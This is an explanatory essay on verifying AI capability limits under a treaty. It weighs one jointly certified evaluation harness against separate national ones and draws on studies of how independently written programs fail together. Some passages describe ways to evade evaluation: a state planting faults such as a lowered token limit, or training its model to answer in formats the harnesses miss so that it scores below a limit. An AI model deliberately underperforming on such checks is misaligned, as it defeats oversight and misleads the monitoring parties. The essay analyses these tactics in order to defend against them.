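# Separate national test tools or one certified tool for checking AI models under a treaty

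## The choice between one shared test tool and one for each country

States that agreed to limit what AI models can do would need software to measure those abilities. This software, called an *evaluation harness* or test tool, runs a model on test tasks, records what it does and scores the result. The states in a treaty could all examine and accept one harness, or each could build its own and compare results with the others. Software engineers and arms control inspectors have faced versions of this choice for decades, and most of the evidence about it comes from their work.

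As of early December 2026, no treaty in force provides for checking AI models, although Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement to restrict AI training. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But in November President Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that checks acceptable to both countries still need research and testing.

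### The parts of a harness

Suppose a treaty forbids its members to release any model that solves more than 50 percent of a set of 100 hacking tasks. In each task the model starts on one computer in a simulated company network and has to find a password on another.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Because a model's output varies between attempts, testers run several trials and then have to decide whether "solves" means succeeding at least once or every time. If a model has a 75 percent chance of finding the password in each trial and gets three trials per task, it will succeed at least once on about 98 percent of the tasks and all three times on about 42 percent (0.75³). The model is therefore far over the limit under the first definition but legal under the second.

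The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. The research group Epoch AI found in *Why benchmarking is hard* that four public code libraries use four different prompts even for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The wording seems to matter little on this test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting, one model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent, and chance could explain that spread with so few questions.

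Agent software, often called a scaffold, lets a model that only writes text take actions. In the hacking test, it would pass the model's commands to the simulated network, return the results, and end the attempt after some number of steps. The evidence on how much the scaffold affects scores is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4 percent with another. The invented treaty's limit falls between those scores. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold accounts for only 0.3 percent of the variance in whether runs succeeded. For two newer models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six pairs of scaffolds differed significantly, by 1.7 points. Token use varied much more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and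 write) per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. If a scaffold had a tight token limit, that difference could affect the score.

Model-serving software loads the model onto chips and generates its text. Its default settings can change a model's score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) traces a change of 11.67 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to one program's built-in penalty on repetition. The harness also sends this software a limit on the length of each answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied only that limit on the same benchmark, keeping the model, prompts and scoring fixed. The model scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55 percent with 256 and 93.18 percent with 1,024, because the shorter limits cut it off before it reached an answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and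 Science, a ten-party testing network, also warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. In a treaty test, the serving software is probably the part that deserves the most suspicion, because the state that owns the model is likely to run the machines too.

Scoring comes last, and the result can depend on the rule used to pick out the final number from an answer. When Verma applied three such rules to the same set of answers, the scores were 54.59, 87.87 and 90.37 percent. A harness could also credit a model that found a password in a file the testers had left behind by mistake, even though checking a password seems safer because it either matches or doesn't.

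A legal limit of 50 percent therefore has no definite meaning until the parties have also settled how to produce the number.

### Secrecy and truthfulness

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper on equipment for measuring nuclear material, uses the arms-control terms for the two sides of an inspection. The *host party* owns the item and makes a declaration about it, and the *monitoring party* has to verify the declaration without seeing anything secret. Under an AI treaty, the host party would be the state whose model is tested.

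*Host certification* is the host party's own assurance that a tool will not leak the host's secrets. *Authentication* is the monitoring party's assurance that the tool reports the real state of what it tests. A tool can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a program that printed "legal" for every model would leak nothing, but its reports would be useless to the monitoring party. A program could also measure correctly and report truthfully while sending the monitoring party a copy of the host's model.

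Each side also wants to be the last to examine the equipment before use. MacArthur and colleagues would ease this conflict by having the monitoring party choose at random among identical copies. The two sides have similar design needs. From a list of 14 design principles, the three physicists struck out only two as irrelevant to the monitoring party and two as irrelevant to the host. Both sides want simple, open equipment and refuse "black boxes", meaning any element that one side supplies and the other does not fully understand. Either can veto the whole design. But the paper assumes that both states are committed to the agreement, and explicitly excludes the case where one is not. That is a large exclusion for an AI treaty, because a state that meant to cheat would have the most reason to tamper with a tool.

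AI testing adds a complication because the monitoring party also has secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while the evaluator must protect the test prompts. Unlike a company publishing benchmark results, a state under a treaty limit wants a low score, and if it knew the tasks it could train its model to fail them. Scher and Thiergart suggest running code that both sides have verified inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that neither side can inspect. They doubted that the chips available in 2024 would withstand attacks by a determined state.

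A *jointly certified tool* is a single test harness that every party to the treaty has examined and accepted for use. *Joint certification* is broader than host certification because each state will host some tests and monitor others. Each state therefore has to be satisfied that the tool protects secrets and gives accurate results before accepting it.

### Three ways to arrange the testing

With one jointly certified tool, the parties agree on the tasks, the code and the settings, freeze that version and use it for every test. All their experts can search the same code for faults, and scores from different countries are directly comparable. But if the experts miss a fault, there is no second tool whose results could reveal it.

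The parties could instead agree on a *specification*, a document that sets out what the harness must do, and have each state write its own harness to meet it. Software engineers call this *N-version programming*, and each program a *version*. An annex to the invented treaty would specify the 100 tasks, the number of trials, the token limit and what counts as finding the password. National teams would then write the code without consulting one another.

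The treaty could instead name only the ability it limits, breaking into company networks, and let each state write its own specification and test items. States could then keep their tasks secret, and one side's misconception about hacking would not automatically end up in every tool. But the results would be harder to compare. If a model scores 48 percent on one state's tool and 55 percent on another's, the second set of tasks may just be easier, and the parties would have to work out what the 50 percent limit corresponds to on each set.

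### How a result can be wrong

An unintentional bug is the most familiar kind of error. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After repairs, the model scored 95 percent, though part of the increase came from using a less restrictive scaffold.

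If every state misreads the specification in the same way, they will all test the wrong thing. Suppose the drafters feared attacks on actively defended networks, but every state's tasks used undefended ones. The tools could all work perfectly and produce the same number, even though it had little to do with the danger. A vague specification is less harmful here than a clear but mistaken one. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read one specification differently, and when two national teams do so, their results will diverge and expose the vagueness. A clear mistake would not cause the results to diverge in this way.

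A *planted fault* is an error that someone puts into a tool on purpose to skew its results. It can look like an accident. Going by Verma's figures, cutting the token limit from 512 to 256 would have lowered a model's score from 92 percent to about 52 percent without any change to the scoring code. An inspector might take the low limit for a careless default, and no one can tell from the score alone whether a fault was deliberate.

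The last kind of error is a false report of a correct result, as when the tool gives 55 percent and the state announces 45. A better tool would not prevent this, so the parties need a record that both receive at the same moment, or one that neither can alter.

| Error | One jointly certified tool | Separate tools, common specification | Separate tools, separate specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | Only inspection and trial runs can find it | Results differ, unless the teams made the same mistake | Results differ, but the tasks may explain why |
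| Shared misreading | Stays hidden | Stays hidden if it lies in the specification | May show, if the states understand the ability differently |
| Planted fault | Skews every test, but all parties can search for it | Results differ if the fault is large enough | Easy to pass off as a difference in tasks |
| False report | A rerun of the same tool can expose it | Another state's result contradicts it | Another state's result contradicts it only weakly |

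### Detecting an error and outvoting it

Suppose two states write tools to the same specification, and the tools give scores of 46 and 55 percent for the same model. The difference may be due to chance. With 100 tasks and one trial each, the score of a model whose true rate is 50 percent has a standard deviation of up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The gap between the scores from two correct tools has a standard deviation of up to about 7 points, so a nine-point gap is unremarkable. If the testers average ten trials per task, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 2.2 points, and a nine-point gap becomes strong evidence that something is wrong.

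More trials do not remove a *systematic bias*, an error that pushes every measurement the same way and so does not average out. Comparing tools can reveal the bias only if it is larger than the gap the parties have agreed to tolerate. A planted fault that lowers scores by two points might go undetected, even though it would move a model from 51 percent to 49.

When two tools disagree by more than chance allows, the parties know that there is an error but not which tool has it. Averaging the results, which gives 50.5 percent, doesn't resolve the disagreement because the average still contains half the error. If a third tool gives 47 percent, two results are close together below the limit and one is apart from them above it, so the parties can adopt the majority's verdict. In general, the parties need 2*f* + 1 tools to be sure of outvoting *f* wrong ones.

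The majority can be wrong. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more tools are wrong on the same input, and if they are wrong in the same direction, they will outvote a correct tool. *Failure independence* means that one tool's failure on an input does not make another's more likely. Having separate teams build the tools does not guarantee this. Ownership also matters among states, because two allies that own two of the three tools could decide every vote.

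If two parties use separate tools and get different results, they can also look for the error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the exact version of the code and all settings. With these records, the two teams could go through the tasks on which their tools disagreed and look for where the runs first differ. That takes time, and each side must show the other material it may prefer to keep secret.

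### What "better" could mean

A state that mainly fears hidden violations wants a test that misses few of them, while a state that expects to be under the limit is more worried about false accusations. The rule for using a second tool determines which of these states it can help. If the parties treat a model as illegal whenever either tool puts it above 50 percent, adding a tool can only increase false accusations. If they require both tools to agree, it can only increase missed violations.

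Cost and the risk of leaks mostly favour a single tool. Each additional tool needs its own authors and examination, and each one that runs beside the model's weights is another program that the host party has to certify. Trust doesn't clearly favour either choice. Officials may believe a result from a tool their own engineers wrote when they would doubt the same result from a shared one. But an accused state distrusts results from a foreign tool, and may accept only those from a tool it helped to examine.

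## What probability theory says about tools that fail together

The technical case for separate tools depends on the tools rarely being wrong together. Suppose each of two tools wrongly scores 1 percent of a model's attempts. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or 0.01 percent.

Each attempt is scored either "solved" or "not solved", so when both tools are wrong they give the same score, and comparing them does not reveal the error. This would hardly matter if the tools' errors were independent and each tool were wrong on 1 percent of attempts. The second tool would then correctly score 99 percent of the attempts the first got wrong, and a majority vote among three such tools would be wrong on only about 0.03 percent of attempts.

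Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) distinguishes the assumption that failures are independent from the weaker assumption that teams working apart will make different mistakes. The weaker assumption can hold even when failures aren't independent, but the 99 percent figure depends on independence.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the population of all programs that teams might write to one specification. For any input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Later writers call θ the difficulty of the input. In this model, commissioning a tool means drawing one program at random from the population, and commissioning two from teams that never communicate means making two independent draws.

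For one known input the draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive, so the next step is to average over all of them, giving more weight to the common ones. If E stands for that average, one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², and therefore

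E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

An example with two coins illustrates the result. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent. One tail suggests that the second condition applies, which makes another tail more likely. In the same way, one tool's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes the other tool more likely to fail.

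The effect is much larger when a few inputs cause all the errors. Suppose that in 2 percent of attempts the model finds the password but reports it in an awkward form, such as backwards or split between two messages. Each team foresees about half of these forms, and which half is random. θ is then 0.5 for the awkward attempts and 0 for the rest. Each tool is wrong on 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent of attempts, as before. But both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5 percent, which is fifty times the rate if they failed independently. The second tool repeats half of the first one's errors, so comparing the two exposes only 50 percent of those errors instead of 99 percent.

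Even that requires the states to compare their results attempt by attempt. If they exchanged only their final scores, they would see nothing wrong, because all the errors in this example are successes that a tool failed to recognise, so both totals are about one point too low.

Better programming doesn't necessarily make the tools more independent. If the teams reduced the awkward attempts from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, each tool would be wrong on only 0.1 percent of attempts. But both would be wrong on 0.05 percent, now 500 times the rate expected if they failed independently, and a comparison would still miss half of one tool's errors. A clear mistake in the specification is the extreme case, because θ is then 1 on the affected inputs.

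Two tools can also fail together when their bugs are unrelated, through what Bishop calls *error masking*. Suppose each tool counts a task as solved if it finds any one of three signs of success, and each has a bug that reports a false sign in a random 10 percent of attempts. The bugs are in different checks. Neither affects the result if a genuine sign is present, because the attempt counts as solved anyway. If 10 percent of attempts show no genuine sign, each tool is wrong on 1 percent of attempts, and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent. That is ten times the 0.01 percent expected if the tools failed independently.

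### What a majority vote adds

Voting does not reduce errors in the password example. On an awkward attempt, each tool is as likely to be wrong as right, so a majority of three is also wrong half the time. The majority result is wrong on 1 percent of all attempts, the same as one tool, and using 51 tools would not lower that rate.

Adding tools to a majority vote generally makes it more accurate on inputs that fewer than half of the possible programs get wrong, and less accurate on inputs that more than half get wrong. With enough tools, the vote gives the answer that most teams' programs would give. Several national tools can therefore correct one team's oversight, but not a misconception that most engineers share.

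Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried invented distributions. In one they considered reasonable to expect, almost 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five versions reduces that rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of the five the formula predicts. Under a less favourable distribution, the failure rate falls as versions are added, up to seven, and then rises.

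Voting can still help despite these results. Eckhardt and Lee also proved that if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version. But the parties can't use the independence formula to calculate how much they would gain.

### Different methods, different mistakes

The Eckhardt–Lee model draws every program from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own population of likely programs and so its own difficulty function, θA or θB. For one known input both programs fail with probability θA(*x*)θB(*x*), and averaging over inputs gives

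E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. When the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance in the earlier formula.

In the hacking test, one tool might read the model's written answer while another ignores the answer and searches the target computer's log for signs that the model opened the password file. Strange wording in the answer would not affect the second tool, but a gap in the log would. Suppose that 2 percent of attempts are hard for each tool, that each tool is wrong only on half of its hard attempts, and that no attempt is hard for both. The tools are then never wrong together. The covariance of their errors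 is −0.0001, which cancels the 0.0001 probability that both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

In the table below, each tool is wrong on 1 percent of attempts, and the last column gives the share of one tool's errors that comparing the two tools would expose.

| Hard attempts that the two tools share | Both tools wrong | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 50% |
| Half | 0.25% | 75% |
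| One in fifty | 0.01% | 99% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

The third row matches independence, so even a small overlap makes the pair worse than two independent tools. Such a pair can still be much better than two tools built in the same way.

Negative covariance occurs in real programs. Bishop describes pairs of faults in nuclear reactor software where one program's wrong answers were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so the two could never be wrong on the same input. Two harnesses would form a similar pair if one erred only by rejecting genuine successes and the other only by accepting failures.

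However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The one demonstration they cite was rather contrived and used 13 programs written by one method and 29 by another. They think it reasonable to expect two methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions. If they do, and the individual programs are equally reliable, a mixed pair will be more reliable than a pair built by one method. If the second method is much worse than the first, the mixed pair can fail more often than a pair built by the first.

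A majority vote among different tools can be wrong more often than any one of them. Suppose there are three kinds of awkward attempt, each making up 0.5 percent of the total, and each of three tools always fails on a different two of these kinds and on nothing else. Each tool is then wrong on 1 percent of attempts. But two of the three tools fail on each kind, so the majority is wrong on 1.5 percent. The third tool disagrees every time, so comparing the results would flag every case in which the majority is wrong. For parties that can stop and investigate, the disagreement may be more useful than the majority's verdict.

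The best way to distribute methods among tools also depends on how the parties use the results. If one correct tool is enough to catch a violation, and the methods are equally good, the parties should spread the tools as evenly as possible across the methods. With five tools and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. Littlewood and Miller found no rule this simple for cases where two out of three tools must agree.

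Letting each state write its own specification probably produces the most diversity, but a common specification can also require different methods.

### Measuring the dependence

The parties could not calculate their own covariance from these formulas. Estimating θ for a single input would take many separately written tools, and a treaty might have two or ten. The formulas also describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written. A particular pair can be much better or worse than the average, so Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between versions instead of assuming a value.

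To be 99 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 inputs, testers need to see about 4,600 inputs in a row without a failure. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, they need about 46,000. If the system is a pair of harnesses, someone also has to establish the correct score for each input.

It takes less work to run both tools on the same attempts and investigate only the disagreements. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) calls this comparison testing and warns that it can never find a fault that makes all versions give the same wrong answer. Suppose the two teams in the password example investigated every disagreement and corrected whichever tool was wrong on that attempt. Each tool's error rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but the remaining errors would all be shared, so later comparisons would find nothing. *The Effect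 of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes the versions more reliable but less diverse.

Real faults may be easier to detect than that calculation implies. When Knight and a colleague examined programs from an earlier experiment, they rarely found two faults that caused failures on exactly the same inputs. More often, two faults caused failures together on some inputs and separately on others. Such a fault shows up on the inputs where it alone causes a failure, and repairing it removes the coincident failures too.

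The average failure rate can also understate the value of a second tool. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which single versions fail on average once in 1,000 inputs, but one version in a hundred fails more than once in 100 inputs. Pairing versions halves the average failure rate, but it cuts the rate a developer can promise with 99 percent confidence from once in 100 inputs to once in 1,000. A treaty body that adopts one tool for years might care more about avoiding an exceptionally bad one than about the average.

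### Correct tools that disagree

Tools can disagree even when all of them are correct. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that nobody can guarantee that correct programs will make the same decisions when those decisions depend on comparing numbers of limited precision. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. If the law forbids scores above 0.6, only the program that adds from left to right will report a violation.

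Rounding both results first would solve this case, but two almost equal numbers can still round in different directions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers. That prevented many false alarms, but any mistake in the shared function would have affected every program.

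Chance variation in the model's performance causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the legal limit is 50 percent and two unbiased tools each have a standard error of 1 point, roughly what 25 trials on each of 100 tasks would give. Each state runs its own trials, so the chance errors are independent. If the model's true score is exactly 50, each tool scores it over the limit half the time, and the two give opposite verdicts in half of all tests. The rate of opposite verdicts falls to about 27 percent at a true score of 49, and to about 4.4 percent at 48, two standard errors below the limit.

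At a true score of 48, one tool would wrongly report a violation in 2.3 percent of tests. If a report from either tool counts as a violation, the rate rises to 4.5 percent, and if the parties require both, it falls to 0.05 percent. Using only one tool would avoid conflicting results, but for a model exactly at the limit, that tool would still be as likely to report a violation as not.

The parties could add a third verdict, "too close to call", for scores between 48 and 52. A model at exactly 50 would then get one verdict of "legal" and one of "illegal" in only about 0.1 percent of tests. The parties would still have to decide what a country may do with a model that scores in this range.

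### A second tool simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2009) found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent, which they describe in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its builders might plausibly claim that its design is perfect. Here "perfect" means only that no design fault will ever make the system fail.

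Let *p*A be the chance that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen input, and *p*B the chance that the simple system has a fault. Both can fail on the same input only if the complex system fails and the simple one has a fault. To be conservative, Littlewood and Rushby assume that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Knowing that the simple system has a fault somewhere still gives no information about whether the complex one will fail on the chosen input, so the chance that both fail is at most *p*A × *p*B.

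The same argument doesn't work for the failure rates of two complex systems. Whether a program is perfect doesn't depend on the input, but a failure happens on a particular input and suggests that the input is hard.

A complete AI test harness is much too complex for anyone to claim it is perfect. But a small program might be simple enough if it only reads a record of the attempts, compares each submitted answer with the password and counts the matches. Suppose the full harness scores 1 percent of attempts wrongly and experts see a 5 percent chance that the small program has any fault. The chance that both are wrong on a given attempt is at most 0.05 percent, a tenth of the figure for the two tools in the password example. This is an average over two cases. The two are never wrong together if the small program is perfect, but they could be wrong together on as many as 1 percent of attempts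 if it isn't.

The experts don't know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that the experts' beliefs about the two may be linked. For instance, an unclear specification could make both programs worse. Suppose the experts think it equally likely that *p*A and *p*B are 0.2 and 1 percent or that they are 1.8 and 9 percent. The averages are still 1 and 5 percent, but the average of the products is 0.082 percent, which is higher than the 0.05 percent you get by multiplying the averages.

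Evidence that the small program is perfect can include a formal proof that it meets its specification, but the specification must also describe what the parties want to measure. The program protects only against errors in the work it repeats. If the serving software cuts the model off before it can answer, a perfect count of the recorded answers will still be too low.

### Errors that are not accidents

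All these models treat programs and inputs as random, with teams drawing programs from a population and inputs arriving at fixed rates. The formulas for votes and pairs also assume that the mechanism that compares results never fails. The models also assume that errors are accidental, which is the assumption least suited to a treaty.

A state that knew about the awkward answer formats could train its model to use them in every attempt. Difficulty would then no longer vary between attempts, so the two tools would fail independently in the Eckhardt–Lee sense, but each would miss half of the model's successes. A model that solved 80 percent of the tasks would score about 40 percent on both tools and pass a test with a 50 percent limit. If the state learned which formats both tools missed and trained its model to use only those, the model would score zero. A state that planted a fault in its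 own tool could also make it fail on attempts that it knew the other tool scored wrongly.

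## Experiments with separately written programs

Researchers measure how often separately written programs fail together by asking many people to write the same program, running all the versions on the same inputs, and looking for inputs on which several fail. Knight and Leveson did this in the mid-1980s because they thought no earlier experiment could show whether separately written programs fail independently.

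### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Knight and Leveson's task came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is that a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. Another research group had already used the specification and run into ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson could rewrite it with those in mind.

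Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They could use reference books but could not consult each other. Each student received 15 examples with correct answers, and each finished program had to pass an entry test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of cases for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

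Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they considered equivalent to about twenty years of service. For each input, a program produces 241 yes-or-no results, most of them intermediate. They recorded a failure if any of the 241 differed from the corresponding result of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly under 1 percent, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 percent. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those.

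Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently at these rates, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. Some of the rest were ordinary slips. One student typed *y*[*i*] instead of *y*[*j*], which caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. The shared faults were usually more obscure. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer. Yet this shared mistake made two or more of the four programs fail together on only eight inputs.

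Another common mistake had the opposite pattern. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231. So the number of programs that share a mistake is a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found programs that failed on the same inputs although their programmers had made apparently different mistakes. Some special cases in the input cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once. Something similar could happen in the hacking test if a model found the password just as it reached its token limit. One harness might lose the end of the answer while another closed its log too early, and both would record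 a failure. Brilliant and her colleagues concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce such faults.

### The dispute over the result

Over the next few years, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students criticised the experiment in papers and talks. Avizienis had proposed N-version programming with a colleague in 1978. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

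Many of the objections were about how the students had worked. Avizienis called their work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than those in UCLA's own published experiments. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27 percent of its inputs, although Knight and Leveson admitted that the experimenters may have chosen difficult inputs. They also argued that better testing would not necessarily help. In an experiment by Leveson and another colleague, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

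The critics also had their own result from UCLA, where six teams had each written a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only two were identical. Knight and Leveson objected that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA team had not published failure rates or tested whether the programs failed independently. Later tests of the six programs found five more faults, two of which were identical. These numbers are very small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing removes individual slips first and leaves shared misconceptions.

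The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the missile program, and the critics took this as a sign of a more serious task. Knight and Leveson replied that it was longer because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, so the programs had less room to differ. The UCLA team had itself concluded that it had specified part of the logic too closely. Each detail that drafters add to a treaty specification would likewise make a misreading less likely but also make the national tools more alike.

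Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a group of programs gives a wrong result only if most of them give the *same* wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which most of them failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't give an answer has failed too. That is true of a flight computer, but treaty inspectors who get three different results can stop and investigate, so Joseph's objection matters more for a treaty than it did for aircraft. The distinction did not matter in this experiment, because a separate vote on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome as before.

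Neither side claimed that voting was useless. According to the figures in the reply, groups of three programs failed on an average of 0.004 percent of inputs, about one-eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, voting would have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 640. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should rely on the larger figure, and they limited that conclusion to the problem they had studied. The critics never showed that a stricter process would have made the failures independent, because nobody had assigned the same task under both processes.

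### One navigation program, written twice

NASA's Langley Research Center had meanwhile sponsored a larger experiment, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors and must detect and ignore faulty ones. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the programmers used methods close to those of the UCLA study, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the research group. The researchers still had to reject the assumption that the versions failed independently. The average program failed on about 0.6 percent of inputs and the average group of three on about 0.02 percent, a thirtyfold improvement.

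Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced these failures to their causes. The sensors sit on the four faces of a pyramid-like frame, and the program makes six comparisons between neighbouring faces to see whether their readings agree. Five teams from three universities didn't deal correctly with the case in which exactly four comparisons fail, generally because they assumed it would never occur. Their programs each mishandled it differently. One shut down the whole system, and another failed in only three of the 15 possible combinations of four failed comparisons.

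Walker and Caglayan attributed the correlated failures of 14 pairs of programs to shared misconceptions like this one. They listed another 17 pairs in which unrelated errors caused failures on the same inputs. For example, one team applied a formula in the wrong coordinate system and another miscalculated a threshold, and both errors caused failures when the sensors were badly misaligned. Having teams at different universities did not significantly reduce the number of shared misconceptions.

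Walker and Caglayan also compared voting with a recovery block, in which one program runs first, a separate check examines its answer, and another program takes over if the answer fails. The recovery block improved reliability more than voting did, provided that the check failed independently of the programs. A program that checks an answer can be much simpler than one that produces it, which may make this condition easier to meet.

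In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the navigation program again. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compares the results with NASA's. Michael Lyu had been one of Knight and Leveson's critics. The teams wrote in C instead of Pascal and worked from a specification corrected for errors that were in the NASA teams' copy. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran every program on 100,000 random inputs.

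Thirty of the 34 programs never failed. The other four failed on between 2 and 2,760 inputs each, and two failed together on 57 inputs. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 63 such inputs, so the total gives no sign of dependence. But the total combines opposite effects, since one pair of programs shared no failures when about 17 were expected by chance, and another pair shared 25 when about eight were expected.

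This is the best evidence for the critics' side. The Hong Kong teams made many of the same mistakes during development. Thirteen got the same display setting wrong, and four forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake 11 NASA teams had made 17 years earlier. The acceptance tests caught nearly all such mistakes, so a good specification and a thorough set of shared tests may remove most coincident failures. But the NASA programs had gone through the same set of about 1,200 tests, and the two projects differed in language, team size and the students' training. Nobody can tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed. Only four programs were faulty, so one more shared fault could also have changed the result.

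Cai and colleagues calculate that a vote among three programs would be about 15,000 times as reliable as one program. They got this figure by dividing the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But any two programs belong to 32 different groups of three, so each coincident failure should be counted 32 times. This correction reduces the improvement to about 460 times. Their alternative estimate, 900 to 20,000 times, relies on the same division. The corrected improvement is still large, and much greater than in the NASA experiment.

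### The missile program written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and correct code. The study combined five agents with 23 models and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random cases to enter the million tests. Forty-eight attempts succeeded. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed, and only four gave wrong answers.

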